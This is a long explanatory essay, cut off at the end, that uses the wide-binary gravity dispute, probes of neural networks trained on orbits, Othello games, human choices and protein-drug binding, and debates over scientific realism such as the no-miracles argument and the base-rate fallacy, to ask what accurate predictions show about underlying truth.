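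In *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems*, Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues (2026) fitted Newtonian orbits to 64 of the 69 pairs of stars they studied. They discarded one of the other five because it is probably a young pair whose stars will drift apart. They think the remaining four are former binaries that passing stars or the Galaxy's tides have broken up. Chae and colleagues instead regard one of these four, HD 189739 and HD 189760, as strong evidence against Newtonian gravity, because its stars move too fast for any Newtonian orbit.

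The choice affects the result for the whole sample. Converted to the strength of gravity, with Newton's value as 1, the main results are:

| Pairs and analysis | Strength of gravity | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 36 pairs, Chae's method | 1.60 | 1.46–1.77 |
| Same 36, Saad and Ting's method | 1.00 | 0.81–1.24 |
| 27 weakly attracting pairs, Pasquini and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.86–1.06 |
| The same 27 plus two of the discarded pairs | 1.37 | 1.19–1.59 |
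| Those 29, allowing for a few outliers | 0.79 | 0.71–1.08 |

If the two discarded pairs are included, the measured strength of gravity matches MOND's prediction. But stronger gravity should raise the speeds of all the pairs, whereas broken pairs should show up as a few outliers among normal speeds. Pasquini and colleagues found that the data fit the second pattern much better. This is a good argument against MOND, though they accept that their sample is too small to exclude it. They cite an estimate that a clear answer needs at least 180 pairs.

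Saad and Ting had also measured the speeds of 57 other pairs to within about 15 metres per second. They report in *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2026) that these speeds conflict with MOND by 2.5 or 1.5 standard deviations, depending on the formula used to join MOND's high- and low-acceleration limits.

A much larger test has been possible since 2 December 2026, when the European Space Agency released Gaia's fourth catalogue, with 66 months of observations (CNRS, *Gaia DR4*, 2026). *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* set out its method before the release so that nobody could adjust it to suit the result.

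If the extra speed is real, adding dark matter will not explain it. If it isn't, a modified version of MOND could still be right. Desmond suggests that Newton's law may hold for quick motions as well as for high accelerations. A wide pair completes an orbit in less than a million years, while gas at the edge of a galaxy takes hundreds of millions. This version of MOND would need a second constant.

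## Machine-learned predictors tested for underlying laws

Astronomers cannot look up the true law of gravity to settle the dispute over wide binary stars. But in a simulation, the researcher chooses the law and generates the observations from it, and can check how much of that law a successful predictor has captured. Neural networks suit this kind of test because researchers can copy a trained network, retrain the copies on new problems and examine how they work inside. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the computer scientist Keyon Vafa describes cases where the truth is known as a test bed. He argues that if a predictor does well in them, we can trust it more on problems where the truth is unknown.

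### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a sun half to five times as massive as ours. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact Kepler ellipse. They recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months, then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each position from all the earlier ones.

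The model's predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it is when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the current state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To find out whether the transformer worked from this state, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an *inductive bias probe*. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. The probe works like this:

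1. Make up a new quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of the positions, velocities and masses, and calculate its value for 100 examples.
2. Retrain a copy of the network on those examples, so that it outputs the new quantity instead of a position.
3. Repeat this for 100 made-up quantities, starting from the original network each time.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new inputs, and measure how close their answers are for each pair of inputs.
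5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

A hundred examples are consistent with many possible quantities, so the probe measures which inputs get similar answers from the copies, rather than whether those answers are correct. If the transformer had relied on the Newtonian state of each orbit, its copies would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

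Vafa and colleagues also retrained the transformer to output the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law makes proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and its values for the rest were poor. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of the output and got five different formulas. One of them was

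force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

Three of the five formulas did not include the distance. The examples and the search program were adequate, because the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples using forces from a simple oracle that relied on the two most similar known states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one retrained network, and the formula above can vary only between 0.54 and 1. It seems more likely that the network's output followed no simple law of mass and distance, and that the program fitted whatever patterns each sample happened to contain.

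A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the force on it can't be worked out from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the retraining data, which left only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The resulting formula, *m*₁/*e*^*r*, gives a force that correctly weakens with distance, but it is still wrong.

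Three leading language models of 2025 did little better, although their training text included physics. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' force estimates for the other positions were poor.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The researchers ran the same kind of test on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board. They trained five types of network on 20 million games, written as lists of moves, to predict the next move. More than 99 per cent of the networks' top choices were legal moves.

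For the probe, the researchers assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and retrained copies of the networks on 100 examples at a time. One score measures whether the copies give the same answer when different sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the other whether they give different answers for different boards. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

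Different boards often allow the same next moves. For pairs of such boards, the transformer's second score was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same gap. Vafa and colleagues also retrained networks to write out the whole board. The predicted boards often had tiles of the wrong colour, but the legal moves on these faulty boards frequently matched those on the true ones. The networks had learned a coarse model that keeps what matters for the next move and ignores other differences between boards.

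The trained network had learned a good deal about the board, even though it scored low and did not group new examples by board. A transformer with random parameters, never trained on Othello games, scored higher for distinguishing boards, at 0.84. But when the researchers retrained both to predict which colour had more tiles, the network first trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent.

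The probe can also test only the candidate models an experimenter proposes. It can show that a network does not extend examples according to the Newtonian state or the Othello board, but the experimenter has to guess what else the network might be using. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Kepler's method or Newton's

The orbit result does not settle whether every network trained only to predict would have failed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separately labelled bins, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed each coordinate from the best-fitting weighted sum of the trained network's internal values, the *R*² was only 0.86, and a circular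 orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances this badly is unlikely to get the force right.

Liu and colleagues trained smaller transformers on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. If the time steps are short, Newton's mechanics gives

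next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one if the sun's pull at each distance is known. In a network limited to two positions, a weighted sum of the internal numbers reproduced the force with an *R*² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 in a network given 100 positions. For the size and shape of the ellipse, *R*² was about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100. The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as an astronomer using Kepler's laws would.

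The curve-fitting network also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less affected by errors in single positions. Choosing between the two by accuracy alone would therefore have meant picking the one that represented the force less precisely.

There are two reasons for caution about calling the other network Newtonian. First, all the suns in this experiment had the same mass. If their masses vary, as they did in Vafa's data, two positions are not enough to determine how strongly a sun pulls, so a network needs at least three. Second, by the formula above, the acceleration is nearly a fixed combination of three successive positions. The force can therefore be read from any network that predicts accurately and keeps its inputs alongside its output, whether or not the network could use the force for anything else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds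 only implicit knowledge and that one has to know what to look for.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that a model with a readable state can still be wrong about how that state changes. They added errors to the rule for these changes in an exact simulation of a cart that must swing up and balance a pole. The state remained perfectly readable, but a controller that planned with the simulation did worse as the errors grew. They also studied trained control systems that forecast the results of their own actions. Some did well at their tasks although their internal forecasts were inaccurate after only a few steps. In one system, they removed the parts that evaluate and choose actions, and planned from the forecasts alone. The versions that worked from camera images then did much worse on two of the three tasks, so the removed parts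 had been compensating for the bad forecasts.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn takes a middle position. He argues that networks often capture real regularities, but in fragments that each work locally and do not combine into a few reusable principles. His account fits the Othello networks better than the view that they learned only surface patterns.

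### A model of human choices

In most sciences nobody knows the true mechanism, so researchers have to test a predictor by changing its inputs in ways that ought to matter. Psychologists have done this with Centaur, a model of human behaviour. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They wrote the experiments out as text and retrained one of Meta's Llama language models to predict each choice.

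Researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back from its training. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to these people's actual choices was about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for specialized cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also did better on a familiar task with a new cover story, and on a gambling task with three options, although its training had included no gambling tasks with exactly three.

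The familiar task was the *two-step task*, in which a player picks a spaceship that usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, then looks for treasure there. If a rare flight leads to treasure, a player who simply repeats what worked will choose the same ship again, but one who plans will choose the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people repeat, some plan and some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated players varied in the same way. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the choice of ship, though its behaviour is consistent with planning. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

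Other critics, Xie and Zhu, tested what Centaur's accuracy depends on. They argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its advantage over specialized models comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat those models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no task, and on some other tasks it did worse than them when the researchers removed the record of earlier choices. For example, if someone repeats their previous choice 85 per cent of the time, a forecaster who knows this can predict their choices fairly well without knowing what the choices are about.

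Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They either removed the instructions, kept only the list of choices, or replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions.

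The false instruction is the weakest part of this evidence, because the record of earlier trials showed people pressing other keys, so a good forecaster should have ignored the instruction. Centaur was also significantly more accurate with the original text than in any altered condition, so it does use some information about the task. The condition with only the choices is stronger evidence. If a predictor can beat a theory of a task without any description of the task, its lead over that theory is weak evidence that it captures how people do the task.

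Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* suggests using Centaur to find where existing theories fall short. Centaur could do this even if it does not work like a mind. If it predicts much better than a theory, people's choices contain some regularity that the theory misses. But the regularity may be only a habit of repeating or alternating choices, so psychologists would have to compare Centaur with theories that include such habits before concluding anything about reasoning or learning.

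### Altering the place where a drug binds

Networks such as AlphaFold 3 predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, will sit on a protein. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested four such networks on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. They replaced the amino acids lining the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. The networks still put ATP in the pocket. When the researchers instead used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should block the pocket, the networks still tended to place ATP there, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

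A network that worked from the forces between atoms should have responded to these changes. Instead, the networks probably match the rest of the protein to its many known relatives, which hold ATP in that position. That works well for natural proteins, but it could mislead someone studying drug resistance, since tumours and viruses often become resistant through mutations in the pocket.

The test is limited because its expected answers come from general chemistry rather than measured structures of the altered proteins. The networks also always output a structure, so they have to place ATP somewhere, and its position alone cannot show that it no longer binds. Overlapping atoms are still an error, wherever the molecule belongs.

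### Predictions or accommodations

Engineers call every output of a trained network a prediction. Philosophers usually contrast prediction with *accommodation*, in which a theory fits evidence used to build it. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that most successful outputs of networks are closer to accommodations, even when the input is new. They reason that training selects a network to fit patterns rather than individual examples, so if a new input has the same patterns as the training data, a correct answer is something the network was selected to give.

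To illustrate this, they trained a network to recognize breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They then measured how often it gave a higher probability of cancer to a randomly chosen cancerous image than to a randomly chosen healthy one. It did so 98 per cent of the time on new slides from the same hospital and 94 per cent of the time on slides from a second hospital, which stained its tissue differently. On Pizzochero and Ratti's account, correct answers for the first hospital are accommodations. Those for the second are a mixture, because the slides share the signs of cancer with the training data but not the staining.

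They also propose a score for how far an answer leans towards prediction. The network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, and the score is the average distance between a new image's list and the nearest lists from the training images, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the ten nearest images, the typical score for the second hospital was 0.11 when the network was right and 0.19 when it was wrong, so its correct answers tended to be on images more like its training data. The network was also less confident about images with higher scores, even when its answer was correct.

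They repeated the analysis with ESM-2, a network trained on tens of millions of protein sequences. They took 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026, years after ESM-2's training data ended, and hid 15 per cent of the amino acids in each. The typical score for ESM-2's correct guesses was 0.17, also low.

One could object that this makes every theory an accommodation, since the bending of starlight that general relativity predicted has something in common with the gravitational effects Einstein already knew about. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that Einstein also chose the theory to satisfy physical principles that did not come from fitting those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A network's success on a new input, by contrast, depends almost entirely on patterns in its training data.

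Their score is less convincing than the argument behind it, because it measures distance in the network's internal representation. Two inputs that differ in an important way will be close together if the network does not represent the difference, much as the Othello networks merged boards. A low score can therefore mean either that an input is familiar or that the network does not represent what is new about it. Slides from the two hospitals had almost the same typical scores, 0.18 and 0.19 with the 1,000 nearest images, although their staining is visibly different.

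Pizzochero and Ratti recommend judging a network by how well it does when conditions change, because a network that relied on one hospital's staining would do well at that hospital and fail elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues measured an *R*² above 0.9999 on new solar systems, but these came from the same simulation as the training data. A network that predicts orbits by continuing ellipses would do as well on them as one that calculates forces. Adding a second sun or a passing star could distinguish the two, because the orbits would no longer be ellipses but Newton's law would still hold.

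## What predictive success is evidence for

A neural network that only continues ellipses predicts the planets' positions as well as one that calculates forces, as long as nothing disturbs the orbits. Even so, scientists usually take highly accurate predictions as a sign that a theory is roughly right about what produces the observations. *Scientific realists* think this is reasonable for mature, successful theories, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Most realists rely on the no-miracles argument.

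### The no-miracles argument

The philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam gave the argument its modern form. Smart wrote in 1968 that if there were no electrons, we would have to suppose "innumerable lucky accidents" in the things that electron theory describes. Putnam wrote in 1975 that every philosophy except realism turns the success of science into a miracle. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

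1. Our best theories predict observations with great success.
2. If a theory is approximately true, we should expect it to succeed.
3. If a theory is far from the truth, its success would be an extraordinary coincidence.
4. Therefore, our best theories are probably approximately true.

Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, calls a theory approximately true if it describes a world similar to ours in its most central or relevant features. Pizzochero adds that Smart's accidents differ from Putnam's miracles. A coincidence, unlike a miracle, can have an explanation. If two friends meet at the market by chance, their separate reasons for going there explain the meeting. Drude's nearly correct ratio for metals was a coincidence of this kind, since physicists now know which two errors cancelled. The third premise can still hold if such cases are rare.

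### How many candidates are true

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that a successful theory isn't necessarily likely to be true, even if false theories rarely succeed, because the probability also depends on what share of candidate theories are true. Suppose 2 per cent of candidates are true, and true ones succeed 90 per cent of the time and false ones 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 are true, and 18 of those succeed. Of the 980 false ones, 49 succeed. The probability that a successful theory is true is therefore 18/67, or about 27 per cent.

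Doctors know the same mistake from screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false alarms. Statisticians call it the *base-rate fallacy*, the base rate here being the share of candidates that are true. With true theories still succeeding 90 per cent of the time, the probability that a successful theory is true varies like this:

| Share of candidates that are true | False theories succeed 5% of the time | False theories succeed 0.5% of the time |
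|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 27% |
| 2% | 27% | 79% |
| 20% | 82% | 98% |

In the middle column, predictive success multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 18, whatever the odds were before. That is strong evidence, but a theory that started with low odds may still be more likely false than true.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, show that the no-miracles argument relies on an unstated base rate. In their version, a theory has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding overall, a true theory 95 per cent and a false one 5 per cent. A successful theory is then 99.7 per cent likely to be true. But these figures are consistent only if about 94 per cent of all candidate theories are true, which is more or less what the realist set out to show.

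Realists reply that scientists do not draw candidates at random. They build new theories on ones that have already passed tests and drop most bad ideas before publication. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that the objection fails because it assumes random sampling. According to *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019), realists defend only "well-established" theories, so the share of truths among theories in general is irrelevant. Both replies give a reason to expect a higher base rate, but neither provides an estimate. Magnus and Callender think that realists with independent grounds for believing most current theories are true don't need the no-miracles argument, while those without such grounds are assuming what antirealists deny.

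Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, propose a way out, which is to estimate the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. With the rates above,

share that succeed = 0.9 × share true + 0.05 × share false

If 40 per cent of the theories a field tests succeed, then about 41 per cent of the tested theories are true, and a successful one has about a 93 per cent chance of being true. Someone who thinks only 2 per cent are true should expect only 67 in 1,000 to succeed.

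Magnus and Callender think it is impossible to count, or even fairly sample, all the theories scientists have considered. Counting only the adopted theories would not help, because scientists adopted them partly for their success. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, thinks a rough range may be enough and defends the method against the philosopher Florian Boge. One of Boge's objections is that a field may contain many groups of theories, each group contradicting the others. At most one group can be true, so if theories from many groups succeed, false theories must succeed often. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but replies that it counts against the assumed 5 per cent success rate for false theories and leaves the method intact. The dispute therefore depends on how often false theories succeed, which one can investigate through the history of science.

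### Successful theories that were false

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists later rejected. They included the theories of phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly released), caloric (a weightless fluid of heat), and the ether (which supposedly carried light). Laudan thought one could find half a dozen such failures for every successful theory whose central entities we still believe in. The *pessimistic induction* is the argument from these cases that today's successful theories are probably false too.

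This argument also has a base-rate problem, as Magnus and Callender point out. If six out of seven successful theories of the past were false, success may be a poor sign of truth, or true theories may have been rare. If 90 per cent of true theories and 5 per cent of false ones succeed, Laudan's proportion would result from about 1 in 109 past theories being true.

Lyons (2015), in *Scientific Realism*, treats Laudan's cases as counterexamples, so his argument needs no inference from past theories to present ones. A single successful theory that was far from the truth refutes the claim that all successful theories are approximately true. Lyons answers the weaker claim, that most are approximately true, by arguing that the failures on Laudan's list are better evidence than anything realists can cite without assuming realism. But philosophers compiled the list by looking for failures, so its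 length is weak evidence of what proportion of successful theories are approximately true.

Realists have also shortened the list of successful theories that turned out to be false. Psillos keeps only theories from mature sciences that predicted something they were not designed to predict, which removes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy and the four humours of medicine. Caloric and ether theories remain, and for these Psillos proposes believing only the parts that produced their successes.

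The speed of sound shows how this might work for caloric. Newton's formula, the square root of pressure divided by density, gives 280 metres per second for air at 0 °C, but the measured speed is 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who accepted caloric, realized that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmed air pushes back harder, which multiplies the speed by the square root of 1.4 and gives 331. The calculation assumes that the air warms, but it works whether heat is a fluid or a form of motion.

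The philosopher John Worrall draws the line between a theory's equations and what it says the equations are about, a view called *structural realism*. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had made the same point in 1900, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. His example was Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as a vibration of the ether. For light that vibrates parallel to a glass surface, Fresnel's formula is

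reflected amplitude/incoming amplitude = sin(*i* − *r*)/sin(*i* + *r*)

where *i* and *r* are the angles of the incoming and refracted rays, and the sign is left out. At 45 degrees on ordinary glass, *r* is about 28 degrees and the ratio is 0.30, so 9 per cent of the light's energy is reflected. James Clerk Maxwell's theory gives the same formula, although what vibrates is now an electric field.

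Fresnel's equations are a favourable example because they survived intact, but Newton's law of gravitation survives only as an approximation. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, a contemporary of Poincaré, remarked that if past failures are a reason to distrust entities, they are also a reason to distrust equations. He thought scientists should keep whatever lasts, and some entities have lasted, including atoms.

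### Finding the working parts in advance

These replies would be more useful if we could tell, before a theory fails, which parts of it will last. Stanford (2003) argues that the realists win "only Pyrrhic victories". If they identify the working parts of caloric theory by checking which ones physicists kept, it is no surprise that the working parts survived, and the method gives no guidance about current theories. Scientists at the time did not always distinguish the working parts from the rest, either. Caloric theorists explained why air warms when compressed by saying that the pressure squeezes out hidden caloric, and Maxwell had no doubt that the ether existed.

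Changing one part of a model and checking whether its predictions change can sometimes identify parts that its predictive success doesn't support. Kepler did this with his false model of Mars and found that the misplaced centre barely affected the longitudes. The test can't show that the remaining parts are true. Changing the electron speed in Drude's model changes his prediction, but the speed he used was wrong. The test also requires someone to think of the change, and nobody in Fresnel's day had thought of a wave without a medium.

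A realist could also ask for more success, or wait longer before believing a theory. Vickers considers this response to the case of Sommerfeld's formula, which was derived from a model with electron orbits that physicists abandoned after about a decade, and warns that realists might extend the waiting time whenever a case turns out badly.

### Explaining success without truth

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that science aims only at *empirical adequacy*, not at true theories. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it says about observable things is true. "Observable" here means perceptible to the unaided senses in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons count, because an astronaut could go and look at them, but electrons do not. One can accept a theory, use it and explain things with it, and remain undecided about what it says about unobservable things.

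Van Fraassen explains the success of current theories by selection. Theories face "a life of fierce competition, a jungle red in tooth and claw", and we no longer see the ones that failed. Jarrett Leplin replied that selection explains why we have successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, auditions can explain why everyone in a choir sings in tune, but not why a particular member can do so.

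One can answer Leplin without appealing to truth. Pizzochero describes Kyle Stanford's proposal that a false theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true one. This is true of Kepler's false model, whose formula for longitude matches the ellipse's in its two largest terms. But we can give this explanation only because we know about the ellipse, and it helps only if there is a true theory for the predictions to be close to.

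Selection explains why a theory agrees with the facts scientists used to choose it, but not why theories sometimes correctly predict things nobody had seen.

### Novel predictions and fitted facts

By the standard that Psillos takes from Worrall and others, a prediction is novel if nobody used the predicted fact in building the theory, even if the fact was already known. Newton's theory predicted the already familiar tides in this sense, and Drude's ratio also met the standard. Fitting the theory to the fact instead is called accommodation.

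The arithmetic of base rates shows why the difference might matter. If a theory has an adjustable number that can match any measurement, it will fit whether it is true or false, so a theory with a 2 per cent chance of being true still has a 2 per cent chance after the fit. A novel prediction that true theories get right 90 per cent of the time and false ones 5 per cent of the time raises that chance to 27 per cent. A second such success would raise it to 87 per cent, but only if false theories that passed the first test were no more likely than other false theories to pass the second. Kepler's false model passed eight extra tests, all of the same kind, because whatever made it right about one opposition made it right about the others.

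In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus give further reasons to value novel success. It guards against overfitting, which Akaike's criterion addresses only where its assumptions hold. It also shows that a theory applies to facts that nobody had connected with it. Mendeleev's periodic table had no place for argon when chemists discovered the gas in the 1890s. Adding a column looked like a patch until chemists used the new column to predict neon and other gases, which they then found.

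Others doubt that novelty matters in itself. John Stuart Mill, John Maynard Keynes and Carl Hempel all thought that how well evidence supports a theory depends on their content, not on which came first. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, asks whether we should trust general relativity less if Einstein had known about the bending of starlight and used it to build the theory. It seems odd that we should, since the theory and the evidence would be the same. Worrall instead asks whether a result follows from the core of the theory or whether someone had to adjust the theory to fit it. By that test, the bending of starlight would support general relativity just as well, because the theory has nothing to adjust that would change how much starlight bends. The date of a discovery is still a useful clue, since a theory can't have been adjusted to fit a fact that nobody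 knew at the time.

Syrjänen also applies van Fraassen's selection argument to novel success. When many scientists try many theories over a long time, some false ones will make striking predictions by luck. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, we should expect one to get all ten right. The Titius–Bode rule for planetary distances may be an example. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, it implied planets at 19.6 and 2.8, and astronomers then found Uranus at 19.2 and the first asteroid at 2.8. But it put Neptune at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. Douglas and Magnus note that nobody had a mechanism for the rule, so its successes supported nothing beyond the rule itself.

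The history of optics also shows that a successful novel prediction may be little evidence for a theory's picture of the world. Siméon Poisson worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. He thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. This was good evidence that light behaves as a wave, but no evidence that the ether exists. An antirealist can accept all of this and say that novel success is a reason to expect more successful predictions.

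### Newton's measurements of gravity

Better evidence about structure comes from measuring the same quantity in different ways. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, find this in Newton's argument for the law of gravitation. A planet on a circular orbit of radius *R* and period *T* accelerates towards the Sun at

*a* = 4π²*R*/*T*²

Newton showed that the formula also holds on an ellipse when the planet is at its average distance. Kepler had found that *T*² is proportional to *R*³, so *a* is proportional to 1/*R*². Each planet therefore gives an estimate of the acceleration that the Sun would cause at any chosen distance. Myrvold and Harper calculate it for a distance seven times the Earth's, in Earth distances per year squared:

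| Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8060 | 0.8055 | 0.8057 | 0.8060 | 0.8069 | 0.8120 |

The six estimates agree to within 1 per cent, although the planets' distances from the Sun differ by a factor of 25.

Newton had a second measurement of how gravity weakens. If an orbit's nearest point to the Sun advances by *p* degrees each time round, gravity falls with distance raised to the power

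3 − (360/(360 + *p*))²

If a planet's orbit keeps a fixed orientation, Newton's precession formula gives an exponent of exactly 2 for distance in the law of gravity. An advance of even 1 degree per revolution would give 2.0055, so orbits are a very sensitive test of the exponent. For Mercury's then-unexplained advance, the same formula gives Hall's modified law, which the Moon's orbit ruled out.

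Newton also compared the Moon with falling bodies. The Moon accelerates towards the Earth at 0.0027 metres per second squared, and it is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are. Multiplying the Moon's acceleration by 60² gives about 9.8, the acceleration of a dropped stone.

A curve that merely fits the data doesn't provide such measurements. Myrvold and Harper fit a quartic, a polynomial up to *R*⁴, to the planets' periods and distances. A least-squares fit misses every period by about half a day or less, whereas Kepler's law misses Saturn's by about six weeks. But for Uranus, which wasn't discovered until 1781, the quartic gives a period of about 170 years instead of 84. Its five coefficients are chosen only to make the curve fit, and no other phenomenon measures them.

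The philosopher Howard Stein asked what evidence Newton had against a law that matches the inverse square at the planets' distances from the Sun but departs wildly from it in between. The planets known to Newton covered only six narrow ranges of distance. Halley's comet, which travels between about 0.6 and 35 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, later crossed most of the gaps. Myrvold and Harper argue that Newton could dismiss such laws without the comet, because they lose the agreement between the measurements without replacing it with anything comparable. This is a good reason to prefer Newton's law but not a proof, as the wide binary stars show for much weaker gravity.

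The agreement also supports a limited claim about how acceleration depends on distance. Einstein replaced Newton's force with curved spacetime but kept that dependence almost unchanged. The agreement doesn't show what gravity is, a question Newton declined to answer.

### Perrin and the number of molecules

Around 1900, many physicists still doubted that atoms existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to count them by finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance (about 2 grams for hydrogen gas).

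In one experiment Perrin suspended tiny grains of a yellow resin in water. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls molecules down while their motion scatters them. If the grains behave like very heavy molecules, they should thin out in the same way, only much faster. At four levels 30 micrometres apart, Perrin found grains in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12. Each grain weighed about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms more than the water it displaced, so

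*N* = *RT* ln(100/12)/(*mgh*) ≈ 7 × 10²³

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *m* the extra mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the 90 micrometres between the top and bottom levels.

Other ways of measuring Avogadro's number had little to do with grains in water. Radium gives off particles that become helium atoms, so one can count the particles and measure how much helium collects. The brightness of the blue sky depends on how many molecules scatter the sunlight. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen results, all between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

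We can roughly estimate the probability of such agreement by chance. If, without molecules, each method could have given any number within a hundredfold range, the chance that a second result falls within 25 per cent of the first is about 1 in 9. Four of the methods rely on the motion of suspended grains and so are not independent of each other, so we count only five methods. The chance that the other four all agree with the first is about 1 in 6,600. Starting from a base rate of 2 per cent, agreement this unlikely would raise the probability that molecules exist to about 99 per cent. The exact figures depend on these guesses, but the base-rate objection is much weaker in this case.

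The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* (2011) gives a similar example from biology, small dense bodies in blood platelets that show up under both light and electron microscopes. It also mentions that scientists often calibrate one method to reproduce the results of another, which weakens such arguments because it would make agreement much less surprising.

Van Fraassen reads Perrin's work differently. He holds that a theory that mentions a quantity should provide ways to measure it, and that their results should agree. Kinetic theory, which explains heat and gases by moving molecules, lacked such measurements until Perrin supplied them. On this reading, the measurements all rely on the theory, so they show that it is consistent and fits what we observe, and one can accept that without believing in molecules.

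This is a fair account of what kinetic theory had been missing, but it doesn't explain why the methods agreed when the theory could have failed the test. Van Fraassen can reply that not everything needs an explanation, and a reader who accepts that will not be persuaded by Perrin. Perrin did persuade most physicists, but they had learned that molecules exist and roughly how many there are, and little about their internal structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* says of the years that followed that "though everyone was converted to atomism, no one understood what atoms were".

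### What each position says about an accurate model

Suppose an astronomer around 1602 knew only that Kepler's simple model, with a circular orbit and an equant, gave the longitudes of Mars at opposition to within 2 arcminutes. The positions on predictive success differ on what the astronomer should believe.

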